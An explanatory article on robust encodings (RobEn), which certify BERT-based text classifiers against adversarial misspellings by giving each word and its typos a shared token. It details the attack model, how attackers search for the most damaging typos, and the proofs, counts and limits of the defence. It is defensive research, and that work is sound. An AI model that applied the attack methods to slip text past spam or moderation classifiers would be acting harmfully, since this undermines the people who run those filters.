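# Robust encodings: certifying text classifiers against typos by giving a word and its misspellings one shared token

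## What do adversarial typos do to a text classifier, and what would a guarantee mean?

Robust encodings defend text classifiers against misspellings chosen to change the classifier's answer. The defence replaces each word of a sentence, misspelled or not, with a token that stands for a cluster of words, and the classifier receives only these tokens. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) present the method, called RobEn, in *Robust Encodings*. The method is attractive because it can guarantee that no permitted misspelling of a given sentence changes the prediction. Many misspellings of a sentence produce the same few token sequences, so a program can check this by running the classifier on all of those sequences.

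Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter separates unwanted mail from the rest, a sentiment classifier marks a film review as positive or negative, and other classifiers decide whether two questions mean the same thing. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes writers who misspell words on purpose to get messages past spam filters and automatic moderation. Swapping two letters can change the label. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review that calls a film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A classifier labels it positive, but labels it negative when "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful".

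### From letters to tokens

Most experiments on this subject use BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to a particular classification task by further training. BERT works on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Each entry has a number that selects a row in a table of vectors (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). The layers of the network then adjust these vectors based on one another. Finally, a small component called the classification head turns the vector of a special token, placed at the start of the text, into a probability for each class. This all happens in a single pass (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it more fully).

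BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 entries, according to *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), far fewer than the number of English words and names. BERT therefore uses subword tokenization, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, splits the text at spaces and looks up each word. If a word is missing, WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that the word starts with, then does the same with the remainder. "Robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness", a harmless split because both pieces have meanings that fit the word.

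A typo defeats this arrangement. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020), "nature" is a single token, but "natuee" is split into "nat", "ue" and "e". No combination of the vectors for those three pieces approximates the vector for "nature", and BERT receives no information that the two strings differ by a single letter.

The damage depends on which word has the typo. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put one keyboard typo into each sentence of a sentiment test on which BERT scored 92.9%. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with the typo in a random word and to 69.0% with it in the word that most influenced the model's output. A typo in the least influential word lowered accuracy by barely a point. Kumar and colleagues added random keyboard errors to both the training and the test texts, so BERT was trained on such errors. With 5% of characters replaced,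 its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on film reviews still dropped from 0.93 to 0.79.

Newer and larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on texts with realistic typing errors. Performance declined on every type of task, but much less on a classification task (does one sentence follow from another?) than on arithmetic word problems. When a tenth of the words had typos, the Qwen models were almost unaffected on the classification task. Altıntaş and colleagues compared three models that differed only in size, with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Across all kinds of altered text, the models lost on average 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean-text accuracy, though the losses were less similar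 for noise, the category that includes typos. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) surveys earlier tests and names GPT-4 as the most resilient of the models compared. All of this evidence concerns the kinds of errors people make by accident, so it gives little indication of what happens when an opponent can try many errors and keep the most damaging.

### The attacker's options

Jones and colleagues allow the attacker one edit to each word in a sentence: inserting a lowercase letter, deleting a letter, substituting one letter for another, or swapping two adjacent letters. The word's first and last letters must stay the same. This restriction comes from psycholinguistic work in which readers still understood words with jumbled inner letters as long as the outer ones were in place. The attacker may turn "the movie was miserable" into "thae mvie wis misreable", but not into "th movie as miserable",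 because that removes the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was".

The typo set B(w) of a word w contains every string that the attacker may put in place of w, including w itself. The rules determine its size, which we can calculate for a word of n letters, where n is at least 3 and no two adjacent letters are equal.

Insertions are the most numerous. Any of 26 letters can go into each of the n − 1 gaps between the first letter and the last, which makes 26(n − 1) insertions. Some produce the same string. For example, adding a "v" either before or after the "v" of "movie" gives "movvie". This happens once for each of the n − 2 inner letters, so 26(n − 1) − (n − 2) = 25n − 24 different strings remain. Deletion can remove any of the n − 2 inner letters, and substitution can change each of them into 25 others. Swaps can exchange any of the n − 3 pairs of neighbouring inner letters.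 Including the unchanged word, the total is 52n − 78, or 26(2n − 3).

| Edit | Word of n letters | "the", "was" | "movie" | "miserable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 25n − 24 | 51 | 101 | 201 |
| Deletion | n − 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Substitution | 25(n − 2) | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Swap | n − 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26(2n − 3) | 78 | 182 | 390 |

A double letter inside a word lowers the number of variants by two, because deleting either letter gives the same string and swapping them changes nothing. A two-letter word such as "is" has 27 variants, and 26 of them are insertions.

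The attacker can alter each word independently, so the numbers of options for each word multiply. The four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 possible versions, the figure that Jones and colleagues report. A computer that classified a thousand sentences per second would need five days to try them all.

For the reviews in SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the same paper gives an average of 10^97 versions per review. The count multiplies with every added word, and a text of 43 five-letter words has about 10^97 versions. A few long reviews therefore determine the mean, and a typical review has far fewer versions, though still far too many to search exhaustively. The attacker in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments may edit at most two words, which allows about 5 million versions of an SST-2 review on average.

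It is unclear whether an attacker with this much freedom is realistic. When Pruthi and colleagues used human readers to check that their attacks preserved meaning, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. But those attacks made fewer typos than one per word, and they left short words and very common ones unchanged. Jones and colleagues consider their large typo sets an advantage, because a system that withstands every combination of typos also withstands all the milder ones. However, the sets can include other English words, such as "ways" for "was" and "toe" for "the", so a reader who sees only the altered sentence cannot reliably recover the original.

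### Four measures of accuracy

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test examples that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a sentence counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one of the 431,842,320 versions. Trying every version is usually impossible, so researchers have relied on two substitutes.

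*Attack accuracy* is the share of examples that a classifier still labels correctly after a particular search for harmful typos. The search may miss some, so attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker search can make it higher. *Certified accuracy* is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation of that input changes the prediction. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because the proof method may fail on a sentence that is in fact safe.

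Suppose that a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A search finds harmful typos for 40 of those, so attack accuracy is 50%. A complete search would have found them for 55, so robust accuracy is 35%. A method of proof succeeds on 20 of the remaining 35, and certified accuracy is 20%. In general

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ standard accuracy,

where the last step assumes that the search also considers leaving the sentence unchanged.

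Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, draw the same distinctions with a short sentence from a review, "you 've seen them a million times". If the attacker may replace up to three characters with their neighbours on the keyboard, they count 2,951 perturbations. A computer can run the classifier on all of these and check whether the prediction ever changes. The typo sets described above are too large to enumerate, so computing robust accuracy exactly requires some way of showing that most of the versions are the same to the classifier.

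Any such guarantee covers only the typos in the chosen set, so a certificate against one-edit typos does not cover words with two edits. A certified prediction can also be wrong, because the certificate only shows that typos in the set won't change it. A classifier that answered "positive" to every review would earn a certificate on each one. Its robust accuracy would still be about 50% on a balanced test, the same as its standard accuracy, because robust accuracy also requires the correct label.

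### The defences available by 2020

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before classification. Pruthi and colleagues built the strongest system of this kind at the time. Their attacker could swap, delete or insert inner letters, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. They tried every possible single edit, so those results are exact robust accuracies against this limited attacker. For two edits they used a greedy search, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One edit reduced BERT's accuracy on sentiment from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%, well below chance. Training BERT on extra examples with random typos lowered its accuracy against one edit to 41.0%, and training it on harmful typos raised it only to 47.0%.

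Pruthi and colleagues' own defence puts a separate word recognizer in front of the classifier. The recognizer is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters between, and it outputs the most likely word. They compared three fallbacks for words it does not recognize: passing the string on unchanged, consulting a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or substituting a neutral word such as "a". With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy rose to 75.0% under one edit and 68.0% under two, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. Swaps had no effect, because exchanging two inner letters leaves the bag of letters unchanged.

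The second recognizer got 6.9% of words wrong and the neutral word 10.6%, yet BERT did worse with the second recognizer, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by a second property, *sensitivity*. They take a sentence, apply every possible edit of one type to a randomly chosen word, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier after correction. Sensitivity is that count divided by the number of edits, averaged over sentences. An attacker who tries ten misspellings of a word has ten chances to change the prediction if they come out as ten different strings, but only one if they all come out as the same wrong word. For BERT, sensitivity over all edit types was 30.3% when unrecognized strings passed through, 14.7% with the second recognizer and 11.3% with the neutral word. Sensitivity is always above zero, because a word with only six possible swaps scores at least one in six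 even if all six give the same output.

Sensitivity also explains why models that work on characters or word pieces did worse under attack than a model with a vocabulary of whole words, even though a typo leaves most of the word intact. After one edit, the whole-word model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a smaller loss than BERT's, while a character model's fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. The whole-word model treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, whereas BERT and the character model receive a different input for each. Accidental errors can give a different ranking. Altıntaş and colleagues found that a byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy to English spelling and grammar errors, against an average of 11% over their 14 models. The experiments differ in many respects, but the contrast is plausible, since accidental errors sample the variants of a word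 and an attacker selects among them.

Correcting typos before classification can also introduce errors. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, using the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because the recognizer replaced correctly spelled names. Sperduti and Moreo note that there is often no single correct form to restore, as with "labor" and "labour". Correction also makes a guarantee hard to give. The recognizer uses the whole sentence as context, so a typo in one word can change its output for another, and checking the words one at a time is not enough to show how typos affect the sentence. Jones and colleagues conclude that computing the robust accuracy of such a system would require an intractable search over all perturbations. Even with a limited search, they found typos that lowered the average accuracy of unprotected BERT to 6.6% over six standard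 tasks.

The other defence, certified training, computes bounds on how far any permitted edit can move a network's output, usually by interval bound propagation, and trains the network so that its predictions stay correct within those bounds. Huang and colleagues did this for a shallow convolutional network. Jones and colleagues give three reasons why the method did not extend to BERT: different typos of a word produce different numbers of tokens, BERT's activation functions do not always increase with their input, which makes the bounds intractable to compute, and the bounds become looser as a network gets deeper.

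## How does a shared token make exact certification possible?

Jones and colleagues avoid these obstacles by changing the network's input instead of the network itself. An encoding function α turns a sentence x into a sequence of encoded tokens, and a classifier g labels that sequence, so the prediction for x is g(α(x)).

The encoding function treats each word separately. A rule π gives the encoded token for any single string, and α applies π to every word of the sentence in turn:

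α(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = (π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(x_L)).

For words that Jones and colleagues clustered beforehand, π looks up the cluster in a table. For all other strings, which include most typos, π picks the cluster of a clustered word that the string could be a typo of. If there is no such word, π gives the string a special out-of-vocabulary token.

The encoded tokens could be arbitrary symbols, since the classifier learns during training what each one means for its task. But arbitrary symbols would waste what BERT learned about English words in pre-training. Jones and colleagues therefore use the most frequent word in each cluster as its token. For the out-of-vocabulary token, they use the placeholder that marks a hidden word in BERT's pre-training. BERT thus receives a sequence of ordinary English words, perhaps with a few gaps. WordPiece now splits only the word that represents the cluster,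 so different typos of a word no longer break into different numbers of pieces.

Jones and colleagues encode each training text, keep its label, and fine-tune BERT on the resulting pairs as they would for any other classifier. They add no misspelled examples, and the training objective has no term for typos.

### Same encoding, same label

If two sentences have the same encoding, g receives the same input both times and returns the same label. This holds for a classifier of any size or design, as long as it is deterministic, so any randomness used during training must be switched off when it makes predictions. By contrast, BERT trained on random typos still receives each misspelling as a different input and has to learn to ignore the difference. An encoding can also remove useful differences. If two words share a token, the classifier can distinguish them only by the words around them, however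 much it is trained.

The same principle applies beyond spelling. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) uses it for classifiers that identify a program's author. An attacker can disguise the author's style by rewriting the code without changing what it does, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another. The defence converts every program to a normal form before passing it to the classifier, both in training and in use. Because the attacker may rewrite the code any number of times, the defence requires all programs connected by a chain of rewritings to have the same normal form, and hence the same label.

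Jones and colleagues let the attacker make only one edit per word, so their encoding doesn't have to be so strict. A sentence may have several encodings, depending on its typos, and the guarantee comes from checking the classifier's prediction on each of them.

### Why the list of encodings is complete

Let R(w) be the set of encoded tokens that the attacker can produce from the word w:

R(w) = {π(v) : v ∈ B(w)}.

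To find this set, a program generates every string in the typo set B(w) and looks up its token. For "miserable" this takes 390 lookups.

The encodings that the attacker can reach from a sentence are exactly the sequences that take one token from each of R(x₁), R(x₂), …, R(x_L), in order.

First, the list includes every reachable encoding. In any permitted misspelling of the sentence, the i-th word is a string in B(xᵢ), so its token is in R(xᵢ). This is true at every position, so the encoding of the misspelled sentence is one of the listed sequences.

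Second, every listed sequence is reachable. The i-th token of a listed sequence is in R(xᵢ), so by definition at least one string in B(xᵢ) has that token. Choosing one such string for each position gives a sentence whose encoding is the listed sequence. This sentence is a permitted misspelling because the attacker may edit each word independently.

So the system gives all permitted misspellings of x the same label if and only if g gives all sequences on the list the same label. If that label is correct, the sentence counts towards robust accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore equals robust accuracy here.

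The first half of the proof assumes that π encodes each word separately. Pruthi and colleagues' word recognizer doesn't, because it uses the whole sentence as context. The second half assumes that the attacker can choose each word's typo independently. If some combinations of typos were forbidden, the list could contain sequences that no permitted misspelling produces. A certificate would still be valid, but some safe sentences would fail to get one.

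### Six passes for 431,842,320 strings

Suppose the four words in "the movie was miserable" have 1, 2, 1 and 3 reachable tokens. The list then has 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 sequences, so six forward passes (runs of the classifier) are enough to check all 431,842,320 versions of the sentence. Finding the reachable tokens takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. The lookup counts are added rather than multiplied because the program can examine each word separately.

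Suppose also that 170 of the 182 variants of "movie" map to token m₁ and the other 12 to m₂, and that 380 of the 390 variants of "miserable" map to s₁, 7 to s₂ and 3 to s₃. All 78 variants of "the" share a token, and so do all the variants of "was".

| Token for "movie" | Token for "miserable" | Versions of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | s₁ | 393,026,400 |
| m₁ | s₂ | 7,239,960 |
| m₁ | s₃ | 3,102,840 |
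| m₂ | s₁ | 27,743,040 |
| m₂ | s₂ | 511,056 |
| m₂ | s₃ | 219,024 |

The versions are spread very unevenly across the sequences. If the classifier is wrong only about the last sequence, it mislabels about one version in 2,000. A test with a hundred random misspellings would miss that error 95% of the time, but an attacker could still find it. The enumeration runs the classifier once on each sequence, no matter how many versions map to it, so a rare error is as easy to detect as a common one.

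Without an encoding, a program can run the same kind of check on the raw strings, but only against a much weaker attacker. Huang and colleagues did this for classifiers that work on characters, and allowed each character only one possible replacement, a neighbouring key. In their sentiment test, checking a sentence took up to 206 passes for one replacement, 21,116 for two, and 1,436,026 for three. They could not check four replacements, and on news articles, which are longer, they had to stop at two.

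Their results also show why a complete check is worth having, since an incomplete search can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They trained a sentiment classifier on harmful typos, and its accuracy was 74.9% against a search for up to three replacements but only 25.8% when they tried every possibility.

### Sentences with too many encodings

The number of possible encodings is still the product of the number of tokens reachable from each word, so it can become very large. If two tokens are reachable from each of 13 words, there are 8,192 sequences, and a fourteenth such word makes it 16,384. Jones and colleagues set the limit at 10,000. When a sentence has more encodings than that, they assume that the attacker succeeds, without running the classifier on them.

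This happened for 0.009% of the test examples, and most sentences have far shorter lists. The rule can only make the reported robust accuracy too low, so the published figures are lower bounds. Over all test examples together, the error is at most 0.009 percentage points, which is negligible.

A program that only checks whether a sentence is safe can often stop early. It can skip the list if the classifier mislabels the clean sentence, and otherwise it can stop at the first wrong label.

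### Attackers who may edit only a few words

Jones and colleagues also consider an attacker who may edit at most b words, since editing every word of a review is an extreme case. The enumeration is still exact if it keeps only the sequences that differ from the clean sentence's encoding in at most b positions.

An unedited word always keeps its token, so editing at most b words changes at most b tokens. Conversely, if a sequence differs from the clean encoding in at most b positions, the attacker can produce it by editing only the words at those positions. The attacker can skip any edit that leaves a token unchanged, because it has no effect on the encoding.

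In the example with 1, 2, 1 and 3 reachable tokens, an attacker with b = 1 can reach four sequences: the clean one, one with a different token for "movie", and two with a different token for "miserable". With b = 2, the attacker can reach all six. A larger budget adds no more sequences, because only two words in the sentence have more than one reachable token.

Something similar happens on real data. Jones and colleagues plotted robust accuracy, averaged over their six tasks, against b, and it stopped falling at b = 4. Typos in four well-chosen words did as much harm to the encoded classifiers as typos in every word. The paper does not explain why, but the likely reason is that few words in a sentence have a second reachable token, and that changing one or two tokens is often enough to flip a doubtful prediction. This also partly answers the worry that the attacker has unrealistic freedom,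 because with this encoding, limiting the attacker to four words would not have improved the measured accuracy.

Jones and colleagues add that earlier certificates, including the one by Huang and colleagues, cannot give tighter guarantees when the attacker has a budget. This seems too strong, because Huang and colleagues' bounds tighten when the attacker may replace fewer characters. But those bounds are approximate, and the budget counts characters rather than words.

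### Certifying a text whose clean version is unknown

Researchers running a benchmark have the clean sentence and can list every variant an attacker could make from it. A deployed spam filter has only the message it received, which may contain deliberate typos. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual procedure in this situation, which is to try to certify the input as received, use the prediction if that succeeds, and abstain otherwise.

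For the procedure to be sound, the check has to cover the unknown clean text. It therefore has to cover every text from which the attacker could have produced the one received, a set that Zargarbashi and colleagues call the *inverse ball*. If the attacker may only insert tokens, for example, the defender has to consider the texts made by deleting tokens from the received one.

With one-edit typos, the inverse ball is the ordinary typo set, so the enumeration described above works unchanged. The following argument is derived from Jones and colleagues' definitions, but they do not report it as a result.

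1. Every edit is reversible by another permitted edit. Deleting a letter undoes an insertion, and inserting one undoes a deletion. A second substitution restores the original letter, and a second swap restores the original order. None of these edits affects the first or last letter.
2. So if the received word v is in B(w), then w is in B(v).
3. This applies to every word, so the clean sentence is one of the permitted misspellings of the received sentence.
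4. The list of encodings reachable from the received sentence therefore includes the encoding of the clean sentence. It also includes the encoding of the received sentence itself.
5. If g gives every sequence on the list the same label, the clean sentence and the received sentence have the same label.

If the input contains "toe", the list covers both the case where the writer meant "the" and the case where "toe" was correct. If the classifier gives every sequence on the list the same label, the system does not have to work out which word the writer meant.

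Step 1 needs some care with words that contain characters other than letters. Jones and colleagues' attacker may delete any inner character but may insert only lowercase letters, so it can turn "don't" into "dont", but "don't" is not in the typo set of "dont". A program that certifies incoming messages would have to add these missing strings to its lists, which is easy because there are few.

A sentence that is safe in the benchmark's sense may still fail this check once an attacker has changed it. The list for the received sentence contains the encodings of the clean text and of other texts one typo per word away from the received one. Some of those other texts are two typos per word away from the clean text. If the classifier gives one of them a different label, the system abstains, even though its prediction for the received sentence was right. An attacker who cannot change the label may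 therefore still be able to prevent a certificate. To rule this out, the classifier would have to give the same label to every text within two typos per word of the clean sentence, which is a much stronger condition than the one robust accuracy measures.

The check takes little compute when the lists are short. A sentence with six reachable encodings needs six passes through the classifier. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing, a general-purpose certificate that classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes around 2,000 passes per input.

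### A constant label may be the wrong one

A certified label can still be wrong. Researchers can find such errors using a labelled test set, but a deployed system can't detect them because it doesn't have the correct labels.

There are also cases where the label should change. Inserting a "t" turns "an immoral film" into "an immortal film", and a reader would probably take the first as criticism and the second as praise. Each phrase is a permitted misspelling of the other, so if either has a certificate, both get the same label, and at least one of the labels is wrong. Robust accuracy does not include this error, because it is calculated with the clean sentence's label as the correct one for all variants. A classifier that follows the changed meaning is therefore scored as wrong.

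*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses "obstinate" for examples like these, where a small edit changes the true label but not the model's prediction. Its text examples use antonyms and added negations, which change the meaning much more reliably than typos do. The problem is better known from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a classifier with a certified defence kept the original label on 96 of 100 images that the researchers had altered to make people see something else. Some of the alterations didn't change what people saw, so some of those 96 labels were still right. For one-edit typos, pairs such as "immoral" and "immortal" are probably too rare to affect the benchmark figures much, but a certificate doesn't show when one occurs.

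### One encoding for many tasks

The proof holds whatever the labels mean and however g computes them, so the same encoding can serve any number of classifiers. In the code that Jones and colleagues published, one script builds the clusters from a table of word frequencies and a list of known words, and saves them in a file. For each of the six tasks, which include sentiment, paraphrase and question answering, the training script loads this file and fine-tunes a separate BERT on the encoded text.

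The reachable tokens of a word are also the same for every task, and so is the list of reachable encodings for a given sentence. Each new classifier must still be trained on encoded text and run on the listed encodings, since two classifiers may give different labels to the same sequence. Sentences with only one reachable encoding don't need this check, because they are certified for every classifier that uses the encoding.

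Certified training has to be repeated for each new task or network. With a robust encoding, the work goes into building the clusters, which happens once for a given language and set of permitted typos. Jones and colleagues build new clusters when the permitted typos change, for instance to arbitrary reorderings of a word's inner letters.

Other researchers can reuse the clusters too. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT classifier on the 2020 clusters to test a new attack against it.

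## Which words must share a token if no typo is to matter?

When every word has only one reachable token, a sentence has a single encoding, and one pass through the classifier covers all its permitted misspellings. The simpler of the two constructions by Jones and colleagues gives every word in a large vocabulary a single reachable token.

Two words need the same token if they have a typo in common. For example, adding a "u" to "at" gives "aut", and so does deleting the "n" from "aunt". The string "aut" can have only one token, so if "at" and "aunt" had different tokens, an attacker could change the token of at least one of them by replacing it with "aut".

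### The word graph

Jones and colleagues start from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of 560 million words from 1990 onwards. They take its 100,000 most frequent words that also occur in GloVe, a published table of word vectors. Their code uses GloVe only to filter the word list, presumably to keep out some of the odd strings found in any large corpus, and does not use the vectors for clustering.

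These words are the vertices of a graph. An edge joins two words w and w′ if their typo sets, B(w) and B(w′), overlap. A typo set includes the word itself, so words that are one edit apart, such as "bad" and "bed", always have an edge. Some words that are two edits apart, such as "at" and "aunt", also have an edge because they share a typo that is one edit from each.

A program can find which words have overlapping typo sets without comparing all of the roughly 5 billion pairs in a 100,000-word vocabulary. It generates each word's typo set, files the word under every string in that set, and links all words filed under the same string. An eight-letter word has up to 338 variants, so 100,000 words of that length would produce up to about 34 million entries.

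### One token for each connected component

A connected component of the graph consists of all the words that can be reached from a given word by following edges. Two words can belong to the same component without having any typo in common, as "at" and "abrupt" do:

| Word | Common typo | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| at | aet | abet |
| abet | abot | about |
| about | abrut | abrupt |

The *connected component encoding* gives each component its own token. It is the finest clustering in which every vocabulary word has exactly one reachable token.

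**Words in the same component need the same token.** Suppose every vocabulary word has exactly one reachable token, and let t be a typo of both w and w′. Then π(t) belongs to both R(w) and R(w′). Each set has only one element, so both equal {π(t)}. The unchanged word w is in B(w), so π(w) is in R(w), and likewise π(w′) is in R(w′). Therefore π(w) = π(t) = π(w′). The same argument applies to each edge in a chain, so all words in the component have the same token.

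**One token per component is enough.** Suppose each component has one token, and every typo outside the vocabulary gets the token of some vocabulary word it could be a typo of. Let v be any string in B(w).

- If v is a vocabulary word, it is in both B(v) and B(w). The graph then has an edge between v and w, so they have the same token.
- If v is not a vocabulary word, it has the token of some word u with v in B(u). Since v is a typo of both u and w, the graph has an edge between u and w, and v has the same token as w.

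In both cases π(v) = π(w), so the only token reachable from w is its own.

The first direction means that any clustering with this property must keep each component whole. It may merge components, or even put all 100,000 words into one cluster, but merging would lose distinctions between words without making the vocabulary any more stable.

With this encoding, one pass is enough to check all 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable", because all four words are in the vocabulary. Robust accuracy doesn't require every version of a sentence to share one encoding, since a classifier may give the right label to several different encodings.

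### Strings outside the vocabulary

A string outside the vocabulary can be a typo of several vocabulary words. Jones and colleagues give it the token of the most frequent one. In the connected-component encoding, choosing any of the others would give the same result, because words that share a possible typo are in the same component and so have the same token. The choice matters only for the agglomerative encodings, which give some of these words different tokens. There, "aet" gets the token of "at" rather than that of the rarer "abet".

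Strings that are not a possible typo of any vocabulary word receive the out-of-vocabulary token. This token cannot weaken the guarantee for vocabulary words, because no permitted edit turns a vocabulary word into such a string. But two unfamiliar names can both receive it, even if their spellings are very different.

### The word that stands for a cluster

The most frequent word in a cluster serves as its token because this leaves the most text unchanged, which keeps BERT's pre-training useful. If a cluster's three words occur 900, 80 and 20 times, using the first as the token leaves 900 of the 1,000 occurrences unchanged, while using the last would leave only 20.

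Fine-tuning also favours the frequent word. If "at" and "abet" share a token, most of the training sentences with that token originally contained "at". Jones and colleagues expect the classifier to treat the token much like "at", which lowers accuracy slightly on sentences with "at" and more on the few with "abet".

The placeholder for strings that aren't close to any vocabulary word suits BERT for a similar reason. In pre-training, BERT learned to guess hidden words from the rest of the sentence, and relying on context is also the best it can do with an unknown string.

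### Short words with the same outer letters

The components merge many common words. Any two words of two to four letters with the same first and last letters share a typo. This lemma follows from the definition of the attack, though Jones and colleagues do not state it.

In the proof, *a* is the first letter, *z* is the last, and the other symbols stand for inner letters. Two different two-letter words can't have the same first and last letters, so five cases remain.

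| Lengths | Words | Common typo | How to reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | az, axz | axz | insert x into the first word | "is" and "its": "its" |
| 2 and 4 | az, apqz | apz | insert p into the first, delete q from the second | "me" and "make": "mae" |
| 3 and 3 | axz, ayz | ayz | replace x with y in the first | "bad" and "bed": "bed" |
| 3 and 4 | axz, apqz | apz | replace x with p in the first, delete q from the second | "but" and "best": "bet" |
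| 4 and 4 | apqz, arsz | apsz | replace q with s in the first, r with p in the second | "love" and "lame": "lome" |

If a letter and its replacement are the same, that word needs no edit, and the typo set includes the unchanged word. This completes the proof for words of lowercase letters.

"Hate" and "hope" can both be mistyped as "hote", so they share a token, which also stands for "he", "have", "here" and "home".

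There are 26 × 26 = 676 combinations of first and last letters, so the words of two to four letters have at most 676 tokens in total. The edits never change a word's first or last letter, so words that differ in either have different tokens. For example, "bad" can share a token with "bed" but not with "bat".

We can also use the lemma to work out the tokens of many common words, because the most frequent word in the component is often obvious.

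| Token | Some of the words that it replaces |
|---|---|
| the | time, take, true, tame |
| that | test, text, tact |
| but | best, boat, beat |
| from | film, firm, form |
| like | love, lame, life, late |
| was | ways, wars, wins |

BERT would receive both "the best film" and "the boat firm" as "the but from". It could tell them apart only if other words in a longer text showed which was meant.

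Two words must share a token even if their variants overlap very little. "Love" and "lame" each have 130 variants but have only two in common, "lome" and "lave". If the encoding gave the two words different tokens, an attacker could use one of those two strings.

### Chains between longer words

The lemma does not extend to longer words. "Horse" and "hinge" have the same outer letters, but all three inner letters differ, so one edit to each word can't make them match. A chain of other words may still connect such words. "Horse" becomes "hose" without the "r", "hose" and "hive" are connected by the lemma, and "hive" and "hinge" can both become "hine".

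*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example of how such merges affect a sentence. The original sentence says that Alex Trebek, the host of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. Encoding changes "host" to "heart", "minor" to "mother" and "Los" to "less", so the sentence ends with "heart of jeopardy!, is recovering from a mother heart attack in less angeles".

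They used the agglomerative encoding, which merges fewer words. But its algorithm merges two clusters only if the graph has an edge between them, so any vocabulary words that it merges are also in the same connected component. The case of "Los" and "less" follows directly from the lemma. The other two pairs have no typo in common, but short chains connect them:

- "minor" and "motor" can both become "mitor", and "motor" and "mother" can both become "moter";
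- "host" and "hurt" can both become "hort", and "hurt" and "heart" can both become "hert".

Nguyen and Chen also measured how often a token in the encoded text matched the word in the clean original. For the agglomerative encoding, the average was 67.8% across clean sentences and copies with increasing numbers of typos. A changed word need not matter to a classifier trained on the encoding, but Nguyen and Chen consider the changes too large for a model trained on ordinary text to work without fine-tuning.

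Many English words are connected by long chains of one-letter edits. To study how people recognize written words, Siew (2018), in *The orthographic similarity structure of English words*, built a graph of 40,468 words. She linked two words if inserting, deleting or substituting one letter turned one into the other. The largest component contained 11,365 words, or 28% of the total. The shortest path between two words in this component averaged 8.78 steps and was at most 31. When she allowed only substitutions, the largest component shrank to 2,468 words, since words of different lengths could no longer be connected.

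These figures don't give the sizes of the clusters in a robust encoding. Siew allowed changes to the first and last letters, which creates connections that Jones and colleagues' graph cannot have. But she connected only words that were one edit apart, whereas their graph can connect words two edits apart.

Siew's results indicate which words are most affected. In her graph, 16,488 words, or 41%, had no neighbour. She notes that frequent words tend to be short and have several neighbours, while rare words tend to be long and have few or none. Counting merged dictionary entries would therefore understate the loss in running text, because short, frequent words make up much of it.

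The attacker can't follow these chains. One edit doesn't turn "minor" into "mother", and no single misspelling could come from both words. They share a token only because the encoding has to satisfy a condition at every word in between. The attacker studied by Wang and colleagues does move along chains, because it can rewrite a program repeatedly. The typo attacker is much weaker, but requiring a single token for each word and its misspellings leads to the same kind of clusters.

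### An exact code for reordered letters

The merging is much less severe for another attack that Jones and colleagues consider, in which the attacker may put the inner letters of a word in any order but may not add, remove or replace any. The outer letters again stay in place. A simple code then determines the cluster:

code(w) = (first letter, inner letters in alphabetical order, last letter).

Both "trial" and "trail" have the code (t, air, l). Reordering a word's inner letters never changes its code, because the code lists them in sorted order. Conversely, two strings with the same code can differ only in the order of their inner letters. Two strings therefore share a code exactly when the attacker can turn one into the other.

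Such a code exists because reordering is an *equivalence relation*. Every string is a reordering of itself, any reordering can be reversed, and two reorderings in a row amount to a single one. Because of this last property, transitivity, the typo sets of two words are either identical or have no string in common, so a chain reaches only words that the attacker could reach directly.

Two words must share a token if they have a one-edit typo in common, even if neither word is a one-edit typo of the other. For example, "love" and "lame" are two edits apart, but "lome" is one edit from each, so all three must share a token.

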